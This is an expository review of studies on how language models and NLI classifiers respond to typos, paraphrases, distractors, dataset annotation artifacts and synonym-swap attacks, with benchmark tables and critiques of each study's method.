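Romanou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used fifteen alterations in four groups:

- Word-level changes introduce typos, delete common words such as "of", split words, merge words, insert runs of up to ten spaces, or put spaces around punctuation.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
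- For paraphrasing, GPT-4o changes a question's vocabulary, its syntax, or whatever it likes.

The six benchmarks are MMLU, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table shows average accuracy on the original questions, then the points lost after five of the changes. A negative number means the score rose. The prompts contained no solved examples.

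| Model | Original | Typos | Runs of spaces | Spaces around punctuation | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | −0.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
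| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 10.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Larger and more expensive models coped with typos little better than smaller, cheaper ones. But the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far above the 10% rate at which MulTypo caused losses of a few percent. Paraphrases leave every word correctly spelled, so part of the difference between the effects of typos and paraphrases arises because the typos change the text more severely.

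Some of the altered questions may also have become unanswerable. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes and flagged only five. Three people checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 94.0% of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged so few, most of the disagreements must be questions that only the people flagged. If one question in 20 were unanswerable, a model that normally gets 80% right would have to guess on those and would score nearly three points lower.

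Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop in the table, 21.6 points, when the prompt was placed in quotation marks. Its score fell to 21.9%, about the level expected from guessing. The scoring program counts only a letter inside a prescribed tag, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required form, and the drop probably reflects something other than misunderstanding.

Models can fail in other ways on tasks that require a longer answer. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, producing lines that could not run, such as "return numbe r", although the program's logic was often intact.

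### Why the paraphrases cost so little

Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model standardizes the questions it rewords, replacing unusual phrasing with the kind of sentence that other models handle best. They also mention that models may prefer text written by a model, or may be robust to rewording. They didn't test any of these explanations.

Standardization would explain why both Llama 3.1 models improved. It also fits Srikanth and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa was usually more consistent on automatic rewordings than on human ones. However, standardized wording alone can't explain why Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.1 points without solved examples in the prompt but lost 3.3 with them. A direct test would need human and automatic rewordings of the same benchmark questions.

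GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points, depending on the type of paraphrase. But every other change except padding also lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected the other models. Its loss therefore probably has little to do with paraphrasing in particular. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored below Qwen3-8B on the original questions, so these figures don't show its best performance.

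Deliberate rewording can also raise scores. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that models trained on specific types of paraphrase could reword instructions to get better results. On average, summaries improved by 6.3%, completed texts by 6.0% and generated titles by 6.4%. A benchmark's original wording is not necessarily the one that suits a model best.

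### Separating wording from difficulty

An average drop doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Let θ be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. V_item is the variance of θ across questions, so it is large when some questions are hard in every version and others easy in every version. V_prompt is the average of θ × (1 − θ), which is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. It equals (1 − consistency) / 2, using Srikanth and colleagues' measure of consistency. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by Var(Y).

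Suppose a model answers six out of ten questions correctly in every version, two in none of the versions and two in half of them. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so Var(Y) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last two questions contribute to V_prompt, which is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

The score was roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial models. These are upper limits on the effect of the alterations, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and any random variation between runs counts toward V_prompt. The scores also cover all fifteen alterations, so they don't mean that half of the variance comes from paraphrasing. A harsher set of alterations would raise them.

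On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the alterations. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning the models have become about equally good at the content and differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could have the same effect, because a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right on about a quarter of its versions, which adds to V_prompt. Guessing seems a likelier explanation for GPQA, whose questions are too hard for many smaller models.

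A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so the size of the change matters too. Spearman's rank correlation measures it, with 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the change in a model's rank. If two adjacent models out of six swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The average ρ was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typos. Since spaces around punctuation barely changed these models' scores, most of the swaps they caused must be between models with nearly equal scores. Quotation marks and line breaks reordered the models much more (0.67 and 0.63).

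### Reasoning and solved examples as remedies

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive to typos, deleted common words and runs of spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the drop in accuracy caused by these changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

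Even the loss without reasoning is smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost from the same changes in the main test. This analysis left out questions for which a program couldn't extract an answer, so part of the loss in the main test may come from answers in the wrong form. The analysis also appears to weight every question equally, while the main test gives each benchmark the same weight.

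GPT-5 rated Claude's written reasoning about two points lower, out of 100, on altered questions, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher ratings. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the alteration has not damaged the reasoning itself. But the rating prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 may have rated some reasoning lower because it led to a wrong answer.

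Solved examples were no more reliable. They reduced Llama-3.3-70B's loss from typos from 7.5 to 6.2 points but increased Qwen3-32B's from 7.5 to 18.3.

### A larger drop on ARC questions

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size to Qwen3-8B, on questions from the easy and challenging parts of ARC. Each model reworded the questions for the other, and the answer options stayed the same. Both models lost far more accuracy from the paraphrases than Qwen3-8B did.

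| Model answering | Part of ARC | Questions | Original (%) | Paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 300 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 299 | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 300 | 84 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 299 | 75 | 69 |

All four scores fell, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But 300 questions give only a rough estimate of its size. For example, if 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the net loss would be 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

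The quality of the paraphrases is a more serious problem. An automatic check confirmed only that each paraphrase differed from the original and was long enough. Navarro Carranza read some of them and found added or missing information. If a model that is right 90% of the time had to guess among four options whenever a paraphrase lost the original question's meaning, its accuracy on those questions would fall by 65 points. Bad paraphrases of about one question in 11 would then be enough to lower its overall score by 6 points.

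That rate is plausible for a small model. In *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged paraphrases by several models. It accepted 96.0% of those by Qwen2.5-32B as equivalent to the original but only 64.7% of those by Qwen2.5-3B. By contrast, three people rated a sample of the GPT-4o paraphrases used in Brittlebench, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) provides the best evidence that the choice of paraphraser matters, because two models reworded the same questions. Choi collected 31,610 questions from MMLU, ARC, MathQA and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent.

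| Questions | Original | Reworded by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reworded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics | 59.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

Accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.9 points with one paraphraser and 1.5 with the other. The general-knowledge result is consistent with Brittlebench. Choi treats the similar accuracy across versions as evidence that the paraphrases are good, but this assumes that wording has little effect on accuracy, and the test is supposed to measure that effect. Both paraphrasers were also given the correct answers and may have added hints to some questions.

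### Consistency, model size and training in RoParQ

Choi built a benchmark from the 10,274 of these questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. The model answered each of a question's three wordings eight times, with the options in a different order each time. A wording passed if all eight answers were right, and Choi kept the question if one or two of its wordings passed.

This filter also selects questions that the model occasionally gets wrong for reasons other than wording. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in any wording, and its errors are independent. Each wording then has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of passing. The chance that one or two of the three pass is about 67%, so the question would probably enter the benchmark even though its wording made no difference.

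XParaCon measures how consistent a model's accuracy is across the three wordings of a question. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over all questions, so each extra point means half as much variation. The table converts the scores back into the average standard deviation in percentage points, so lower values there are better.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | General knowledge after training | Mathematics after training |
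|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 26.4 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.7 | 11.6 | not trained | not trained |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.4 | 7.4 | not trained | not trained |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.4 | 6.1 | not trained | not trained |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 2.8 | not trained | not trained |

Choi concludes that larger models are generally more consistent. The clearest example is the improvement from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B, but the filter exaggerates this gain because it selected questions on which the 8B model was inconsistent. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on general knowledge, and Qwen3-4B was more consistent in mathematics than the larger Qwen3-30B.

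Choi then fine-tuned three small models to write a paraphrase of each question and check that the same option was still correct before answering. Consistency improved in five of the six comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B improved most on general knowledge, but the filter probably contributed here too. It had picked questions on which the original Llama was inconsistent, and any change in the model's behavior would probably make it more consistent on those questions. Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

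Choi gave only the trained models a prompt that asked for the paraphrase and the check, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the training.

### Memorized questions, changed meanings and sensitivity to wording

Navarro Carranza suggests that the ARC scores may partly reflect memorization. ARC dates from 2018 and is freely available online, so its questions and answers may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a question and its answer could get the original wording right but fail on a paraphrase. Its original score would then overstate its ability to answer science questions.

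A drop in accuracy on reworded benchmark questions doesn't by itself show that a model memorized the originals. Accuracy can also drop because a paraphrase changed the meaning, or because the model is sensitive to wording even in questions it has never seen. Two controls would separate these causes. People can check every paraphrase and remove those that change the answer. The tester can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training data was collected, and reword them in the same way.

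| Cause | Old questions, unchecked paraphrases | Old questions, checked paraphrases | New questions, checked paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | Drop | No drop | No drop |
| Memorized questions | Drop | Drop | No drop |
| Sensitivity to wording | Drop | Drop | Drop |

If the drop has several causes, it should shrink from one column to the next. A sensitive model's answers may also change in both directions without lowering the average, as with Verma and colleagues' reworded entailment pairs, so a tester should count changed answers as well.

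None of the three benchmark studies included new questions. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that he did not search for the ARC questions in training data. The small losses in Brittlebench, which includes ARC, suggest that memorized wording was not a major influence on those models' scores, though standardized wording could have offset some of the loss. Rewording only the question is also an incomplete test of memorization, because a model may recognize the question from its unchanged answer options.

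Paraphrases from a model trained to cause errors have much larger effects than ordinary paraphrases. Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model for paraphrases that kept the meaning, varied the wording and led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested each model on paraphrases of factual questions it had originally answered correctly. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 answered 4.5 to 9.9% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the dataset and the version of the paraphraser. With five paraphrases per question, it answered at least one incorrectly for 12 to 26% of the questions. The other models failed on 21 to 55% with a single paraphrase.

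These failure rates come from paraphrases designed to cause errors, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's wording would cause one. DeepSeek-V3 checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning in both training and testing, so the paraphraser may have learned to make changes of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 misses.

New prompts with checked paraphrases exist for a different kind of question. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which of two things a model would rescue first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded their 285 prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 versions that two other models both accepted. They read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning.

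Rewording changed the rate at which four models chose the person or animal by −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some of the estimates are imprecise, and for one model the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. The test gives some evidence that rewording doesn't push these decisions strongly in one direction. Neither option counts as correct, so the test can't show whether paraphrases make models answer factual questions wrongly.

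## What the cases share, and what causes the failures

The table compares the designs of the main tests. "Nothing" in the fifth column means the tester can prepare the items without running the model.

| Test | What changes | Does the correct answer change? | Weakness probed | What the tester needs from the model | Check by people | Did retraining help on a new variant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
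| AddSent | Sentence added to a paragraph | No | Overstability | Answers | Crowdworkers filtered the sentences and answered the questions | Little, unless the training distractors varied |
| GSM-IC | Irrelevant sentence added to a mathematics problem | No | Use of irrelevant facts | Nothing | Researchers checked the sentences | Unknown |
| GSM-NoOp | Clause that seems relevant added to a problem | No, but critics dispute this | Use of irrelevant facts | Nothing | No human scores | Unknown |
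| CatAttack | Unrelated sentence or misleading hint added | No | Distraction | Answers of a cheaper model | Researchers solved the problems that also misled the main target | Unknown |
| Breaking NLI | One word | Usually, to contradiction | Overstability | Nothing | Three crowdworkers judged each pair | Unknown |
| NLI stress tests | Tautology, typo, antonym or number | Only with antonyms and numbers | Reliance on shared words and other cues | Nothing | Annotators checked samples | Not for one of two models; unclear for the other |
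| SCPN | Sentence structure | No | Oversensitivity | Answers | Crowdworkers relabelled samples | Not tested |
| Rewriting rules | A word or punctuation mark | No | Oversensitivity | Answers | Experts accepted or rejected each rule | Not tested |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The whole question | No | Oversensitivity | Nothing | People wrote and compared all rewordings | Slightly, after training on generated questions |
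| Typos chosen by search | One or two letters | No | Oversensitivity | Answers and confidence | People judged 50 altered reviews | No, after training on random typos |
| Typos in translation | Letters in many words | No | Oversensitivity | Nothing | Natural errors came from real writers | No, from one kind of error to another |
| Brittlebench | Typos, spacing or wording | No | Oversensitivity | Nothing | Three people checked samples | Unknown |

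Most of these changes don't affect the correct answer, so a model could pass by ignoring them. Only Breaking NLI and the antonym and number tests detect a model that also ignores changes that matter. A developer who relies on the other tests could therefore make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes but also blind to relevant ones, as happened with the sentiment model that learned to label almost any statement about immigration neutral.

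None of the tests requires access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues call this a black-box setting, where a tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. They consider it more practical because companies usually keep their models' parameters private.

The last column shows that most of the gain usually disappeared when researchers tested a retrained model on a new variant. Perhaps the training data lacked the examples that would have taught the model a general rule, or perhaps the model can't learn such a rule from examples. Most experiments that try to distinguish between these explanations use NLI.

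### Guessing the label from one sentence

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained the fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MultiNLI's pairs from genres that appear in the training data. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

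They call the cues behind this result annotation artifacts, meaning patterns that come from how people wrote the examples. To find them, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction equals the label's share among hypotheses containing the word, divided by its share among all hypotheses. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 80% of those containing "nobody" are, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.333 = 2.4. For a word unrelated to the label, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to each count to keep rare words from topping the list.

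Many of the cues have an obvious origin. "Nobody", "no" and "never" indicate contradiction because negating a caption is a quick way to contradict it. "Sleeping" also indicates contradiction, since it rules out almost any activity in a photograph, as does "cat", probably because SNLI has many pictures of dogs. Some cues may come from the instructions, which gave workers "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment. Length is another cue, because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words and a neutral one by adding details.

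The classifier must be combining many weak cues, because even the most telling words are too rare to explain the result on their own. The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, which sees both sentences, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. They conclude that ordinary scores overestimate what NLI models can do. That seems right, but the hard scores also show that ESIM uses the premise. The classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that relied only on the same cues would score close to zero there.

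Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a version of InferSent that reads only the hypothesis. On six of the datasets, this model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent. The first two MultiNLI figures are for the development set.

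| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
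| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The gains were largest where crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, but crowdworkers can't be the only source of cues. On SPR, whose hypotheses were generated by a program, the model without premises beat the best published system. A reader can often judge SPR sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, although using it alone isn't inference from a premise. A high score without the premise is therefore a warning about the dataset, but it doesn't prove that every correct guess came from an accidental cue.

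A low score is no guarantee either, as Schlegel and colleagues point out, because a model that reads only one sentence can't detect cues that depend on both, such as word overlap. On a very hard dataset, the full model may also score little better than one that reads only the hypothesis. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI dataset, reports that RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the two harder parts, while a version without premises scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The full model gained little from the premises, even though the hypotheses contained few cues.

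### HANS: hypotheses built from the premise's own words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models treat shared words as proof of entailment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In their challenge set, HANS, every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Naik and colleagues' earlier word overlap test added words, which lowered the overlap.

HANS tests whether a model relies on three heuristics, each narrower than the one before: that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete phrase or clause within it. These heuristics often work. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge". HANS therefore has 15,000 pairs where the heuristics give the right answer and 15,000 where they don't. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Guessing would score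 50%, because there are two possible answers.

| Heuristic | Pair where the heuristic fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Complete phrase or clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

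BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. ESIM and Decomposable Attention did even worse than BERT on HANS, scoring at most 3% in each of the three groups where the heuristic fails.

Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they weren't using the models' rule.

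The training data did little to correct that rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that fit the shared-words heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to treat negation as an exception and still rely on shared words for other pairs.

Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%, raised the scores of BERT and ESIM to nearly 100% throughout. Their earlier failures therefore came from the training data. Decomposable Attention was still right on only 26% of the pairs where the shared-words heuristic fails, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Its design was at fault, because it takes no account of word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the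 doctor" however many examples it sees.

Even BERT's improvement was partly superficial. McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some sentence types left out, then tested the model on those types. When the added pairs included passive premises only as examples of non-entailment, BERT rejected every passive pair that was a true entailment, although it had accepted all of them before retraining. It had apparently learned to associate the passive with non-entailment. In other cases the training did generalize. BERT correctly classified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", even when the added pairs included no such swaps.

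Model size also matters. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* compared two sizes of BERT with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. Where the shared-words heuristic fails, BERT-base scored 54.7% and BERT-large 83.4%. Where the clause heuristic fails, both scored lower and the gap was wider, with BERT-base at 4.9% and BERT-large at 44.7%. The larger network evidently learned more from the same few counterexamples, so the data alone don't fully explain the failures.

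The 54.7% is also far above the 16% that McCoy and colleagues reported for BERT-base trained on the same dataset. On subject–object swaps, one copy scored 0% and the other 72.9%. MultiNLI contains so few relevant examples that small differences in training may determine which rule a model learns. A single copy's HANS score is therefore weak evidence about the whole design.

### Inoculation: a small dose of the test

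Adding 30,000 examples shows what a model can learn from plenty of extra data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith wanted a quicker diagnosis, so in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* they trained an already trained model further on a small number of challenge examples, sometimes as few as 100. They stopped when its score on the original development data had not improved for five passes through the examples, then tested it on new items from both the original and the challenge data.

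| Result | Suggested cause | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score catches up and the original score holds | The original data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't adapt to such inputs | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because their cues differ | Numbers, adversarial SQuAD |

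The NLI models were ESIM and Decomposable Attention. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap. Neither model improved much on spelling errors, and a version of ESIM that also takes individual characters as input did no better. The length mismatch result means little for ESIM, because its score was initially only 2.5 points lower on that test.

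ESIM also closed the whole gap on the number test with 100 sentence pairs, which is suspicious because that is too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that a program with three simple rules scores above 80% on this test. ESIM had probably learned similar rules, and they made it worse on ordinary pairs. The test is therefore a weaker measure of knowledge of numbers than its name suggests.

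For adversarial SQuAD, they used Jia and Liang's distractors. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary questions had dropped by 7%. They suspect that it learned to rely less on the last sentence of a paragraph, as Jia and Liang's retrained model had.

In the first outcome, a model that catches up has shown only that it can handle new items from the same generator. It may just have learned to skip the words "and false is not true", as Naik and colleagues' retrained BiLSTM did. A stricter version of inoculation would train the model on one set of phrases and test it on another.

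The second outcome depends on how many challenge examples the model is trained on. A model that learns nothing from a few hundred misspelled sentences might learn from a few hundred thousand, as Belinkov and Bisk's translation system did. That system still failed on other kinds of misspelling, so the model may indeed have a weakness, but inoculation alone doesn't establish it.

Later work found the third outcome again. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) gave RoBERTa-large 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables, and the model improved on the altered tests but got worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses challenge sets to improve models as well as test them, and addresses the suspicion that inoculation teaches a question-answering model the challenge set's artifacts.

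### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

All this assumes the altered items are fair. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption for two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Both attacks replace words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Their developers had reported high success rates.

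Morris and colleagues showed people each original beside its altered version and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the meaning was the same. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, and a reader may call two sentences similar even when they differ by one crucial word. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". These averages don't show what share of the texts kept their meaning. In one case, TextFooler changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's switch from positive to negative was reasonable.

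A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Readers could tell altered film reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the embeddings of the whole sentences, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the attack's success rate against BERT, in percent, and the average rating for meaning.

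| Dataset | Success, original attack | Success, stricter attack | Meaning, original | Meaning, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | not rated | not rated |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But the stricter attack probably underestimates the problem, since a cutoff of 0.9 must also exclude many good synonyms. The true success rate of fair swaps lies between the two columns. Real failures remain, such as when BERT's classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive after "film" became "films".

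The choice of cutoff can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler used looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better.

Language models now write many of the alterations, and their sentences are more natural but still need checking. Many of the apparent failures that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni checked by hand in 2025 were not real faults. Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve this either, because the two judges in the dispute over GSM-NoOp often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant.

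### Old failures and newer models

A fair test can still mislead if readers apply its result to the wrong model. Bowman calls this underclaiming, and the citations of Jia and Liang's 2017 scores that he criticizes are one example. He also sampled ten papers on the analysis of pretrained models from a leading 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone surveying the field would therefore compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. The gap between old and new models can be large. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

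Bowman attributes this to developers rerunning the tests that earlier models passed on each new generation, but seldom the tests they failed. He accepts that exaggerated claims also do harm, but warns that a company that sees its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it understands nothing, even when they raise real harms such as bias.

He separately argues that absolute scores are almost useless as a measure of ability on test sets that contain only items a particular model got wrong, such as ANLI. That model scores 0% by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. One could build such a set for a careful person too, from items where that person disagrees with the majority. The argument is weaker for HANS and Breaking NLI, whose designers chose items by type rather than by a model's answers.

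Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the tester designed the items to trick it or a similar model. For HANS, someone following this proposal might report that one copy of BERT-base accepted every subject–object swap, that BERT-large later got 99.4% of them right, and that the designers built the pairs to defeat a suspected shortcut. This description is more accurate and much less alarming than "language models ignore word order".

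A high average score is still not sufficient evidence of understanding. Schlegel and colleagues argued in 2020 that comparing a model with people by a single average score hides the model's reliance on cues. In MultiNLI, for example, only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the shared-words heuristic. If the test data has the same proportion, a test of 10,000 pairs contains about seven of them, and a model that gets all seven wrong loses only 0.07 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice. The overall HANS score also hides this reliance, because BERT's near-perfect results on some cases and near-zero results on others average out to about 55%, which looks like guessing.

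Bowman's rule and this objection therefore address different mistakes, and results from recent models are a reason to take both seriously. DeBERTa nearly matched people on Jia and Liang's distractors, but the large language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 still seemed to use MultiNLI's cues.
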